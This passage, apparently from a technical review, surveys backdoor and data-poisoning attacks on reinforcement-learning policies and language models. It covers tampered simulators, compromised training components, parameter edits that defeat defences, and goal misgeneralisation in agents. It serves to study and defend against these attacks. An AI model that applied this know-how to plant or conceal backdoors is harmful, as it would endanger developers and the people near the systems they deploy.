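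Altering 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, was enough to make the poisoned policies take the wrong action 99% to 100% of the time when the cue was present. In Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in the air with a paddle, a clean policy lasted 723 steps on average with the cue constantly on the screen. The policy poisoned by the stronger attacker lasted 24 steps and the one poisoned by the weaker attacker lasted 26, so control over the agent's actions made almost no difference in this game. Without the cue, both poisoned policies lasted slightly longer than the clean one.

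*Execute Order 66* (Foley, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at the US Navy, the US Naval Academy and the University of Maryland, then removed the attacker's control over rewards as well. Its attack changed only observations, moving no colour value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which a person would hardly notice.

One of the two attacks by Foley and colleagues needs no added cue. The attacker picks a single scene that the agent does not meet in training, and the poisoned agent misbehaves when it gets there. Foley and colleagues compare this to a driverless car that drives well everywhere except on one particular road. They tested the attack on Seaquest, a submarine game with 18 possible actions, and altered 25% of the observations. In the chosen scene, a clean policy fired up and to the right about 72% of the time. The poisoned policies instead moved left, down, or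 down and left, whichever the attacker chose, with average probabilities between 66% and 93%. But their scores in normal play fell from about 1,700 to between 840 and 950, a drop that any developer would notice. The other attack, which used a cue, produced the wanted action in Breakout 97% to 99.5% of the time with 5% of observations altered, and lowered scores in normal play only slightly.

This attacker leaves rewards and actions unchanged but has to read the victim's learned parameters during training. When Foley and colleagues prepared the false data on a different network instead, the victim never took the action the attacker wanted in any of the four cases, even with all of its training data altered. Keeping the parameters private during training would therefore have stopped this attack, at least in the form they tested.

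*BadRL*, a 2024 paper by Cui, Han and colleagues, reported a successful attack that falsified only 0.003% of training steps in Pong and Breakout and 0.002% in Qbert and Space Invaders, about a tenth of the share in TrojDRL. The poisoned policies took the wrong action every time the attacker showed the cue, and kept 94% to 100% of normal performance without it. When Cui and colleagues ran TrojDRL with equally few false steps, the cue triggered the wrong action 99% of the time in Pong but only 16% to 35% of the time in the other three games.

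BadRL gets by with so little because the attacker concentrates on the situations where the wrong action does the most damage. The damage in situation $x$ is

$$Q^*(x,\pi^*(x))-Q^*(x,a^\dagger),$$

the future reward that a perfect player would lose by taking the wrong action once. To estimate it, the attacker needs a simulator of the task, which TrojDRL did not require. In the main version the attacker also overrides the agent's actions, and Cui and colleagues found that success fell without that power. They call the attack black-box because the attacker need not know the learning algorithm. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, object that it requires full access to the task and to the gradients of the agent's network, which show how its outputs respond to small changes. The objection seems fair, since BadRL uses these gradients to prepare its false data. The figure of 0.003%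 therefore describes an attacker who touches very little but can see a great deal.

SleeperNets dispensed with the simulator, the gradients and the control over actions. The attacker has broken into the training machine, waits for each episode to end and then changes some of the recorded observations and rewards. Rathbun and colleagues began by proving that the older method, which pays fixed false rewards, has to fail in some tasks. Suppose that whenever the cue is present, the attacker pays 1 for the wanted action and $-1$ for any other. Suppose too that the wanted action ends the episode at the first step, while another action leads to a place where the agent can take the wanted action again and again. With $\gamma=0.9$, obeying at once earns 1. Disobeying once and obeying from then on earns

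$$-1+\frac{0.9}{1-0.9}=8,$$

so a learner that looks ahead will disobey at the first step.

SleeperNets instead adjusts the false rewards to what the learner can expect to earn later. Let $V_\pi(x)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect from situation $x$ onwards in the true task, and $V'_\pi$ the same quantity in the falsified one. Rathbun and colleagues proved that, with a perfect adjustment,

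$$V'_\pi(\tilde x)=\pi(a^\dagger\mid\tilde x),\qquad V'_\pi(x)=V_\pi(x),$$

where $\pi(a^\dagger\mid\tilde x)$ is the probability that the policy takes the wrong action when it sees the cue. By the first equation, the value of a situation with the cue depends on nothing except this probability, so the best policy always takes the wrong action there. By the second, ordinary situations keep their true values, so the best policy for them stays the same. A learner good enough to find the best policy in the falsified task will then acquire the backdoor and lose nothing in normal play. The proof assumes that the cue never occurs naturally and that the attacker knows the values exactly. In practice the attacker estimates them from each finished episode. The false rewards can also become very large, and Rathbun and colleagues concede that a developer who looks for outliers might find them.

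Rathbun and colleagues tested the attack on two Atari games, a racing game, a simulated robot car, a highway merge and a Bitcoin trading task. The attacker could alter between 0.005% and 0.5% of the observations, depending on the task. In all six tasks, the poisoned policies took the wrong action 100% of the time and achieved at least 96.5% of the normal return. They also tested simplified versions of the two older attacks, TrojDRL and BadRL, chosen because they need less access. These worked well in Breakout but not in every task. On the highway merge, TrojDRL had a success rate of 57% and BadRL 0.2%.

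These are the best results from several settings, each averaged over three training runs. In the racing game, SleeperNets reached 100% with one setting and 22% with another. An attacker who gets only one attempt cannot tune the settings and should expect less than these best results.

Three of the four attacks require the attacker to change rewards, and the fourth requires the attacker to see the parameters. The later Daze attack works through a simulator that has been tampered with and requires neither ability.

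### Poisoned demonstrations and fixed data files

Some attackers can alter only the file of recordings they supply, not the training run. Two more recent studies cover this case.

Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) studied imitation learning in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*. A trained agent drove a simulated racing car, and a second network learned to copy its choices from camera images. The attacker added a cue to some images in which the agent accelerated but left the recorded actions unchanged, so an annotator checking each action against its image would have found them all correct.

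The attack altered 5% of the images with acceleration, or 2.31% of the whole data set. The poisoned policy accelerated on 96% of images with the cue, compared with 31% for a clean policy. Without the cue, its average reward was 839, compared with 841 for the clean policy. Reward stayed roughly stable until the attacker had altered 70% to 80% of the acceleration images, so a developer watching average reward would have missed even very heavy poisoning.

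The mechanism needs a cue that correlates with one answer, but it doesn't need false labels. Such a cue can arise by accident, as the crisp surfaces did in the earlier simulator example.

The other study concerns offline reinforcement learning, in which the learner works from a fixed dataset and never tries actions itself. Common offline methods avoid actions that are rare in the dataset, which gives them some protection against crude false records. *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an attacker can get around this protection by choosing which records to alter. The attacker can change observations, actions and rewards in 5% of the dataset but cannot alter the training process. The attack picks the records whose outcomes differ most from a trained network's predictions, which are the ones a learner has most to learn from.

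Poisoning influential records lowered reward more than poisoning randomly chosen ones. In a simulated two-legged walking task, with the cue appearing at every tenth step, a policy poisoned through random records earned 2,972 points, while one poisoned through the same number of influential records earned 452. Without the cue, the two policies earned 3,485 and 3,430. In a hopping task, reward with the cue fell to 1,031 for random records and to 33 for influential ones. The difference was smaller in a third task, with a running robot, where the policies earned 3,310 for random records and 2,873 for influential ones.

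More false data did not always make the attack better. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the share of false data to 10%, normal reward in the hopping task fell from 1,941 to 937, which would have exposed the attack. They describe the attack as having a high success rate, but their tables give only rewards, not how often the policy took the intended action. The tables also lack an unpoisoned policy for comparison, although the text gives normal reward in the hopping task as about 2,000.

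| Study | Task | What the attacker could change | Share altered | Wrong action with the cue | Performance without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiourti and colleagues | Six Atari games | Observations and rewards; in one version also actions | 0.025% | 99–100% | Near normal |
| Foley and colleagues | Breakout | Observations (parameters visible) | 5% | 97–99.5% | Slightly reduced |
| Foley and colleagues | Seaquest, one chosen scene | Observations (parameters visible) | 25% | 66–93% | About half of normal |
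| Cui and colleagues | Four Atari games | Observations, actions and rewards | 0.002–0.003% | 100% | 94–100% of normal |
| Rathbun and colleagues | Six tasks | Observations and rewards | Up to 0.005–0.5% | 100% | At least 96.5% of normal |
| Kalra and colleagues | Racing game | Images in a data file | 2.31% | 96% | 839 against 841 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Three robot tasks | Observations, actions and rewards in a data file | 5% | Not reported | About 1,940 against 2,000 (hopping task) |

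The Seaquest row covers the three target actions that differed most from the correct one. A fourth target action was close to the correct one and did not reduce performance in normal play.

### Does the number or the proportion matter?

These studies give the amount of false data as a percentage, which is informative only if a larger data set dilutes the false items. The best evidence that it may not comes from language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes work by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 false documents into the training text. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

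The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. The backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in models of each size.

Smaller experiments gave the same result. Souly and colleagues took a partly trained model and taught it to switch from English to German on cue, with false items making up between 0.1% and 5% of the data. Success depended mainly on how many false items the model was trained on. The same was true when they trained a finished model further to comply with harmful requests on cue, which is the case most like retraining a guidance policy on new recordings. However, the attack needed more false items if many of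 them arrived in the same training step, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

A small calculation shows how a learner can depend on either the number or the proportion. Suppose $k$ of $n$ scenarios are false and contain a mark that appears nowhere else, and that in each of them the recorded answer exceeds the prediction of the honest parameters by $r$. Training now chooses a weight $w$ for the mark. It tries to fit the false scenarios but pays a penalty, set by a constant $\lambda$, for large weights. With the honest parameters held fixed, it minimises

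$$k(r-w)^2+\lambda w^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w=\frac{k}{k+\lambda}\,r .$$

The total $n$ does not appear. With $\lambda=50$, 50 false scenarios give the mark a weight of $r/2$ whether the collection holds 1,000 scenarios or 100,000. But many training programs use the average error instead of the sum. The result is then

$$w=\frac{k}{k+\lambda n}\,r .$$

With $\lambda=0.05$, 50 false scenarios among 1,000 again give $r/2$, but among 100,000 they give only about $r/100$. The averaging learner in the earlier calculation also depends on the proportion of false scenarios, so with 100,000 scenarios the 167 replacements would become 16,667.

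Nobody has yet tested in the same way which case describes a neural control policy. None of the six control studies held the number of false items fixed while changing the size of the data set. In SleeperNets, the attacker stopped altering data whenever the backdoor was working perfectly, and the share altered fell to 0.001% in Breakout and 0.0006% in the trading task. This hints that a policy may need a certain number of false items and few after that. However, the attacker resumed whenever the backdoor became less successful, so the experiment does not show how long it would have lasted without more altered data.

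There is also reason to expect a difference, because a language model trains on a fixed body of text, whereas many reinforcement learners discard old experience as they improve. Foley and colleagues point out that false data made for an earlier version of the policy lose their influence, so an attacker has to keep supplying more. This may be why TrojDRL altered 20,000 states, far more than 250. The attacker may equally have had no reason to use fewer, since BadRL later succeeded with a poisoned share about a tenth as large.

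If the effect of poisoning depends on the proportion of false scenarios, the fictional vehicle's developer can make it safer by adding clean ones. If it depends on their number, 50 planted scenarios are as dangerous among 10 million as among 100,000, and a certified defence that tolerates a fixed number of false items offers no more protection as the data set grows. A faulty simulator is worse still in that case, because it produces more false scenarios the longer it runs. At one false scenario in 1,000, a run of 100,000 scenarios contains 100 false ones and a run of 10 million contains 10,000.

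### What games can show about target choice

The main strength of these experiments is that the researchers know exactly which data they falsified and can train a clean policy for comparison. Investigators of a real failure would seldom have either advantage. The experiments are therefore good evidence that false data caused the behaviour and that a normal average score does not rule out a backdoor. Attacks have worked on several kinds of learner, so it would be surprising if guidance policies were immune.

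These experiments provide less evidence about whether a policy can learn to pursue the wrong object. Their wrong action is a fixed command, such as accelerating or merging right, whereas a vehicle heading for a decoy has to adjust its commands as the decoy's position changes. None of the six studies recorded which of several candidate objects an agent chose. Ma and colleagues' grid with two goals comes closer, but it has no neural network or camera. Having to adjust its commands does not necessarily make the fictional vehicle safer, because if false data corrupt only the object scores, the rest of the system will still steer accurately towards the wrong object.

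Success rates also count single decisions, while guidance depends on a long series of them, so a figure such as 96% does not show how much damage a backdoor can do. In the walking task, the policy that Zhao and colleagues poisoned earned 452 points with the cue at every tenth step but 3,166 with the cue at every twentieth, close to its normal 3,430. With a little more time between errors, it mostly recovered. Kalra and colleagues showed the poisoned driving policy the cue up to 100 times in each drive. Showing it at random moments lowered average reward only from 833 to 795, but showing it when the policy was nearly certain of a different action lowered reward to about $-4{,}700$. The same backdoor can be almost harmless or disastrous, depending on when the error occurs and whether there is time to correct it.

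In a simulator, the cue usually appears as the same pixels in the same part of the image. A real camera would record it from different distances and angles, in changing light, and sometimes behind other objects. The success rates for image-based tasks are therefore probably higher than they would be on a physical vehicle, but only physical tests can measure the difference.

The percentages of altered data transfer even less well. BadRL's simplified version reached 99% in Breakout and almost nothing on the highway merge, in the same study and with the same learning algorithm. Rathbun and colleagues note that the Atari games were highly susceptible, which is why they added other tasks. A developer can't multiply 0.003% from a game by the size of a guidance data set and treat any smaller number of altered records as safe. A failed attack in another task wouldn't establish a safe level either,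 because altering different records might have worked.

A simulation closer to the fictional vehicle would place several objects in each scene and count how often the policy reaches the wrong one. It would also vary the number of false scenarios and the size of the data set separately. Most of these experiments measure secrecy by the average score, but a careful developer would check more than that, so the developer should be allowed to look for odd rewards and shrinking margins.

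## Experiments with tainted simulators and physical robots

### Correct rewards for misreported events

A simulator is the most direct source of false scenarios because it generates them. Developers download it themselves, so its supplier does not have to break into a data store or a training machine. The supplier also controls what each simulated action leads to, which is what reinforcement learning is meant to discover. A developer can therefore compute every reward correctly and still train a bad policy, because the rewards are based on false results of the actions.

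Rathbun and colleagues studied such a supplier in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*. Their attack, Daze, works even if the supplier cannot read the rewards and does not know which task the developer will set. Rakhsha and colleagues' attacker knew the true environment, so it could pick a bad destination for unwanted actions. Daze needs a penalty that works in almost any task, so it uses loss of control.

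During training, the simulator occasionally shows the agent a cue. If the agent responds with the action the attacker wants, training continues as if the cue had never appeared and the agent had acted normally. If it takes any other action, the simulator replaces its commands with random ones for a while. Random commands work badly in nearly every task that requires training, so the agent receives less reward and learns to take the attacker's action when it sees the cue.

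Suppose the fictional vehicle has three possible commands in some scene, with expected rewards of 1, 0.4 and 0.1 if it steers well afterwards. The attacker wants it to choose the third, which would earn 0.1 on a real vehicle. In the tampered simulator, that command earns 1 when the cue is in view, because the vehicle moves as though it had given the best command. If it gives either of the other two, the simulator carries out one of the three at random. This would earn 0.5 on average with good steering afterwards, but the vehicle loses more reward while it remains out of control. The reward code correctly scores what happened each time, so a developer who recalculated the rewards would find no error.

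### Two theorems and their assumption

The general argument is hardly longer than the example. Write $V^*(x)$ for the most reward an agent can expect from situation $x$ in the true task, $Q^*(x,a)$ for the same quantity if it first takes action $a$, and $|A|$ for the number of actions. An agent that obeys the cue can still earn $V^*(x)$. One that disobeys starts with a random action and can at best act perfectly afterwards. Obeying is therefore strictly better if

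$$V^*(x)>\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a}Q^*(x,a),$$

which is true unless all actions are equally good in $x$.

This is the assumption that random action is never optimal. Rathbun and colleagues give a stricter formula for it, which requires that for any policy that does no better than chance in some situation, another policy does strictly better in every situation. Few tasks meet that condition, because an agent may already act perfectly in situations that never lead to the one where it acts badly. The proofs need only the weaker inequality above.

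The first theorem states that every policy that is optimal in the tampered simulator takes the attacker's action whenever the cue is present. The second states that such a policy is also optimal for the true task in every situation without the cue. This holds because an agent that obeys the cue never loses control, so the tampering does not reduce its reward. For continuous actions such as wheel speeds, the first theorem guarantees only that the agent comes within a chosen tolerance of the attacker's action.

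Some situations violate the assumption, such as a choice between two equally long routes. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the attack should still work if the agent can later reach a situation where random action does harm. The fictional vehicle would violate the assumption only in the last moment before it reaches an object, when no command can change the outcome and the policy would therefore learn nothing from a loss of control.

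A larger gap lies between optimal policies and trained ones. Rathbun and colleagues conclude that standard algorithms will produce policies with the backdoor because those algorithms are designed to find optimal policies, but training a neural network rarely produces one. Experiments are needed to test whether training gets close enough to an optimal policy for the backdoor to be learned.

### Results in simulation

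The experiments used four Atari games, three tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo and two purpose-built robot tasks. The MuJoCo tasks were Half Cheetah, a running robot, Hopper, a hopping robot, and Reacher, a robot arm. In the continuous tasks, an action counted as matching the attacker's choice if every component was within 0.2 of it, on a scale from $-1$ to 1. The table compares Daze with two earlier attacks that alter rewards. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

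| Task | Daze: wrong action with the cue | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | Normal return after Daze (clean policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 3.3% | 20.3% | 1,628 (1,736) |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 7.5% | 25.6% | 2,322 (2,085) |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 0.0% | 65.5% | −5.1 (−5.4) |
| Robot at an intersection | 92.3% | 99.8% | 65.5% | 227 (238) |
| Robot waiter | 93.2% | 74.5% | 5.4% | 393 (441) |
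| Q*bert | 99.3% | 100% | 88.2% | 18,052 (17,322) |
| Frogger | 99.9% | 100% | 95.7% | 480 (380) |
| Pacman | 99.4% | 100% | 98.6% | 592 (629) |
| Breakout | 97.6% | 100% | 98.5% | 466 (477) |

In the games, access to rewards gave the older attacks almost no advantage. In the MuJoCo tasks, Daze did far better than the older attacks, but this comparison is weaker because those attacks were designed for a fixed list of actions and Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them to continuous ones. They suggest that a better adaptation may exist. The MuJoCo cue was also an artificial flag in the data, which is easier to learn than anything that would appear in a camera image.

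Daze kept most, though not always all, of the normal performance. The waiter's return fell by 11%, but results varied so much between runs that a developer could easily attribute the drop to chance.

Success also depended on the learning algorithm. Policies trained with a second algorithm took the attacker's action at least 99.5% of the time in all three MuJoCo tasks. Those trained with a third did so 74% of the time in Breakout, and 90% when the cue appeared about three times as often. In Hopper, however, success fell from 94% with the cue in 0.5% of steps to 86% with it in 2%.

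These shares are small, but the number of false observations is large. The MuJoCo and robot tasks took 2 million training steps each, so a cue in 1% of them means about 20,000 false observations, before counting the steps without control. If a scenario is a whole trial of 100 steps, and the cue appears independently at each step, the share of scenarios with at least one cue is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

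A certificate that tolerates 50 false scenarios is therefore no protection against a tampered simulator, even one that behaves correctly 99% of the time.

Tampering is hard to detect because developers often add noise to observations and actions to help a policy cope with the real world, and a supplier could present the tampering as part of this feature. Existing defences also need clean data for comparison, which a developer with only the tampered simulator does not have. Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators, whose code developers can inspect, but add that inspection can miss tampering. A developer could also run the same commands in a second, independently written simulator, but it would be difficult to distinguish tampering from ordinary differences between the two physics models.

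### A collision at an intersection

Rathbun and colleagues then moved the poisoned policies from the two robot tasks onto physical machines. They believe this was the first time a backdoor in a reinforcement-learning policy caused harmful behaviour in real robots.

In the first task, a small wheeled robot with a depth camera had to wait for another robot to cross an intersection before crossing it. The reward function was sensible, giving 200 points for reaching the other side and deducting 100 for a collision and 5 for every step spent in the intersection before the other robot had cleared it. The robot waited and then crossed safely unless the cue, a small object, was in view. When it was, the robot accelerated and drove into the other robot. In one filmed run, it had already begun to stop when the cue came into view, and it then drove on.

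The penalty for collisions could not prevent this. When the agent accelerated in response to the cue, the simulator moved it as if it had acted normally, so accelerating did not cause the collision that the same command causes on a real floor. The developer had set the penalty correctly, but the policy had never learned that accelerating when the cue was present would cause a collision.

In the second task, a larger robot had to carry a ball on a plate to a table three metres away. It moved carefully and delivered the ball without the cue, but when the cue was present it turned sharply left, hit a wall and dropped the ball.

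The success rates of 92.3% and 93.2% come from simulation. For the physical robots, the evidence is videos and, for each task, a plot of speeds from two runs. The plots show a clear shift when the cue was present. The first robot almost never turned, and the second almost always turned left. This shows that the backdoor can survive the move to real hardware, but not how often it does. Rathbun and colleagues also made the move easier by giving the real and simulated rooms nearly the same dimensions and using flat walls to hide the background from the camera.

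### A robot with sensors the attacker could not influence

If a policy's only sensor is a camera, an outsider can influence its sole source of information. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Backdoor Attacks in Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, tested a small wheeled robot that also had a laser scanner. The robot had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles, and its policy received a colour image and 36 distances from the scanner. The attacker could place a printed patch on the floor in the camera's view but could not affect the laser readings.

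A conventional safety controller between the policy and the motors also used the laser. It limited speed, smoothed sudden commands, steered away from obstacles and could brake in an emergency. It stayed on throughout the physical tests, and the attacker had no access to it.

| Attack | Wrong behaviour with the cue | Reached the goal without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.1% |
| SleeperNets | 21.3% | 88.7% |
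| TrojDRL | 34.5% | 85.6% |
| BadRL | 57.0% | 87.3% |
| New attack | 83.5% | 89.1% |
| New attack with one fixed cue | 43.4% | 86.0% |

The three older attacks had success rates close to 100% in many simulated tasks, but they did much worse on this robot with the same share of false data as the new attack. The new attack varied the cue's appearance during training, so the policy learned to respond to a family of similar patches. With a single fixed patch, its success rate fell by almost half. With a different learning algorithm, the new attack had a success rate of 76.3%, and the older ones had rates between 11.9% and 46.5%.

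Huang and colleagues attribute the failure of fixed cues partly to the laser. Its readings differ from one approach to the next, so the policy receives the same patch with different distances and may respond differently each time. They also blame lighting, viewing angle and background, which would affect a robot with only a camera just as much. They did not test a camera-only robot or one with the safety controller switched off. The additional sensors did not prevent the attack. They probably made it harder, but the experiment can't show by how much.

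A second sensor might give only limited protection. In the earlier calculation with weighted features, the right target led the decoy by 0.4. If the laser adds 0.3 to that lead, a mark on the decoy has to add more than 0.7 to its score instead of more than 0.4. But training also sets the laser's weight, and false scenarios in which the laser disagrees with the recorded answer can reduce it. If the weight falls to zero, the lead is 0.4 again. A fixed rule outside the network does not have this weakness, because false scenarios cannot change it.

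Even the fixed controller did not stop every dangerous command. In one photographed run, the robot drove straight ahead into a collision, although the controller had the laser readings. Huang and colleagues don't explain why it failed to intervene. The overall rate of 83.5% is hard to interpret because it combines driving at an obstacle with left turns, right turns and stopping. A controller that prevents collisions would not need to block a stop. The paper gives neither separate rates for these behaviours nor the number of trials.

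The attacker also needs more power than the threat model includes. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can insert a small share of false samples but can't change the rewards. Their method also trains the policy directly towards the wrong action on those samples, though, which requires control over the training objective. A contractor who ran the training would have that control, but a supplier of recordings would not.

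### Backdoors that need no false scenarios from outside

A developer could check every recording, write the simulator in-house and still end up with a backdoor. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated two ways this can happen, both in six Atari games.

In the first attack, the attacker supplies a software component that stores the agent's experiences until the learner uses them. The experiences arrive clean, but the component falsifies some of them in memory. The resulting policies took the attacker's action at least 96% of the time in three games but 23% to 31% in the other three. Even in those three, the cue lowered the score by 41% to 78%. Without the cue, the policies kept 76% to 100% of normal performance.

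Retraining from scratch does not remove a backdoor if the compromised component remains in place, because the component also falsifies the new run. Vyas and colleagues infer this from how the component works and did not test the component against defences based on retraining. Replacing the component before retraining should remove the backdoor, but the developer first has to suspect the component. Developers rarely inspect such parts, since even small changes to them can spoil training. Ordinary software has precedents, such as torchtriton, a malicious package that some users of the machine-learning library PyTorch installed in place of the genuine one.

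In the second attack, the attacker changes some of the learned parameters after training so that a path through the network stays inactive in ordinary scenes but forces the chosen action when the cue appears. This requires no training data or access to the training run. When the cue appeared, the edited policies took the attacker's action between 99.25% and 100% of the time. Four of the six policies kept at least 94% of normal performance, and the other two kept 85% and 87%.

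Two published defences, SHINE and BIRD, restored policies that TrojDRL had poisoned but failed against these edits. In Pong, where scores run from $-21$ to 21, the TrojDRL policies scored 20 or more after treatment, while the edited policies scored about $-20$. In Breakout, treated TrojDRL policies scored 330 with one defence and 275 with the other, while the edited policies scored 5 and 17 respectively.

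Vyas and colleagues also derived a limit on how much an edit can harm normal performance. In ordinary scenes, the edited policy earns the same as the original policy with the altered neurons removed. Let $J$ be expected return, $\pi$ the original policy and $\pi_p$ the one without those neurons. For a network with one hidden layer whose actions follow a normal distribution,

$$|J(\pi)-J(\pi_p)|\le 2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{B}{\sigma(1-\gamma)}\right].$$

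Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\delta$ limits how much the next states differ between the two policies, $B$ measures how strongly the output depended on the removed path, and $\sigma$ is the spread of the actions. An edit that removes little of importance therefore has little effect on ordinary tests. However, the bound is often too loose to be useful. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the first term alone allows a difference of $198\,r_{\max}$, although the total return cannot exceed $100\,r_{\max}$. The Atari networks are also structured differently from the one in the theorem, so the measured scores are better evidence that an edit can go unnoticed.

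These attacks limit what a certificate about training data can guarantee. A compromised component replaces the training procedure $T$, so the policy may fall outside $\Theta_k(D)$ even if every scenario in $D$ is true. A developer can detect edits made after training by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of the parameter file when training ends and checking it before use. This check does not detect edits that a supplier made before delivering the network. For that case, Vyas and colleagues call for records of each model's origin and monitoring during operation.

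### From indoor robots to a guided vehicle

The robot experiments show that a backdoor can pass from a simulator to a physical machine with a noisy camera. This removes one reason for doubting the results from games, since a developer cannot rely on the difference between simulation and reality to disable the backdoor. The varied training that developers use to make ordinary skills work outside the simulator may also help the backdoor transfer. When Huang and colleagues stopped varying the size, angle and lighting of the cue during training, the attack's success rate on the real robot fell from 83.5% to 56.7%.

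These success rates are a poor guide to how well a backdoor would work on a guided vehicle. Both teams used slow robots indoors, with the cue close to the camera, so they did not test the long distances and bad weather that might make a backdoor less reliable outdoors. However, a faster vehicle would have less time to recover from a wrong decision.

As in the game experiments, the wrong action was a fixed command, and neither team tested a choice between targets. The proofs for Daze also concern a single fixed action. The experiments support the claim that a tampered simulator can corrupt a guidance policy, but so far only the theory and simple simulated tasks support the claim that it can redirect the policy from one object to another.

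The difference also affects which backdoors a safety controller can counter. A controller that limits speed and smooths commands can weaken a backdoor that produces abrupt movements, as may have happened to the older attacks on Huang and colleagues' robot. It would not stop a backdoor that steers a vehicle smoothly towards the wrong object, because that movement stays within the controller's limits. To catch that error, a check would have to identify the object the vehicle is approaching, using software that does not depend on the same training.

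## False scenarios caused by design errors

Even without an intruder, a developer can teach a policy the wrong target by mislabeling data, using a simulator that leaves out a class of object, or overlooking a regularity in the training scenes. Some studies of these errors record which of several objects an agent chose, a measurement missing from the poisoning experiments.

### Three mistakes in training the fictional vehicle

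The learner in the earlier calculation averages 1,000 contributions and has a margin of 0.4. If marking the decoy by mistake swaps the first two entries of a contribution, from $(0.6,\,0.2,\,0)$ to $(0.2,\,0.6,\,0)$, each wrong label lowers the margin by 0.0008, and it takes 501 of them to make the vehicle select the decoy. The intruder, who could pick the most damaging contribution, needed only 167.

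Scattered slips are therefore fairly harmless, but wrong labels with a common cause are not. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 scenes show fog, the annotators confused the two objects in 30 of those, and the policy has separate parameters for fog. Its margin in fog is then

$$\frac{10\times 0.4-30\times 0.4}{40}=-0.2,$$

and the vehicle heads for the decoy in fog, although only 3% of all labels are wrong. Testing may not reveal this. If the same annotators labelled the test scenes and made the same mistakes, the faulty policy agrees with 75% of the labels in fog, while a policy that always picked the right target would agree with 25%.

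Now suppose every label is right, but the simulator is incomplete. It contains drums and crates but no bollards, and the designated object is a drum. A drum has a lid and a roundness of 1, while a crate has no lid and a roundness of 0. With a weight $a$ for roundness and $b$ for the lid, a drum scores $a+b$ and a crate scores 0. Training may settle on $a+b=1$, but the simulated scenes don't determine the individual values of $a$ and $b$. If a bollard has a roundness of 1.5 and no lid, it scores $1.5a$, which is higher than the drum's score whenever $a$ exceeds two thirds. Policies with $a=0.9$ and $a=0.1$ therefore give identical scores in every simulated scene, but on a real street the first steers towards bollards.

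Surroundings can cause the same confusion. If the drum always stands on gravel in training and the crates never do, a policy can succeed by recognising either the drum or the gravel. If a crate is later on gravel and the drum is on grass, a policy that gives more weight to the gravel picks the crate. A proof that tolerates a certain number of false scenarios does not cover this mistake, because every scene was real and correctly labelled, and only the collection as a whole was misleading.

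### Agents that kept their skill but pursued the wrong object

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in reinforcement learning. In this failure, an agent in a new environment keeps its skills but pursues a different goal from the one that earned it reward in training. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random has lost its skills, which is a separate failure.

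In the video game CoinRun, the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In a maze, an agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In another task, the agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The reward code was correct in all these tasks.

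Another maze test is closer to the fictional vehicle's choice. The agent had learned to reach a yellow line, and its training had never required it to separate colour from shape. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

A developer who inspected the CoinRun agent's internals might still have misread its goal. One part of the agent chose actions and another estimated future reward. The estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there, which suggested that the wall was the goal. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, because the part that chose actions had learned to move right.

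These agents learned from rewards, but *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the definition to any learning method, as long as the model can still achieve the intended goal in the new setting. The definition therefore also covers a vehicle that learns by copying an operator.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured object choice on a much larger scale. They trained 108 agents, some on one object and others on two in succession, to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, making 100 attempts for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

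The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though training had not prepared them for such choices. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a single score, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Each agent had acquired something close to a ranking of objects, including ones it had never seen in training.

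Shape usually influenced these rankings more than colour, the opposite of what happened with the yellow gem. A developer therefore can't rely on a general rule about which feature a policy will follow. However, Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history.

Agents retrained on a second object for 3 million steps still favoured features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents' preference for it grew stronger and they learned less about the new features. Retraining the fictional vehicle on new scenes in which the drum still stands on gravel could therefore make the original mistake worse.

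### How many corrective scenes are enough

Breaking the regularity in a few training scenes can reduce the error. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of levels reduced it greatly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines how small this share can be. It calls a level "distinguishing" if a policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly can fall more than $C$ short of the best possible return for the right goal.

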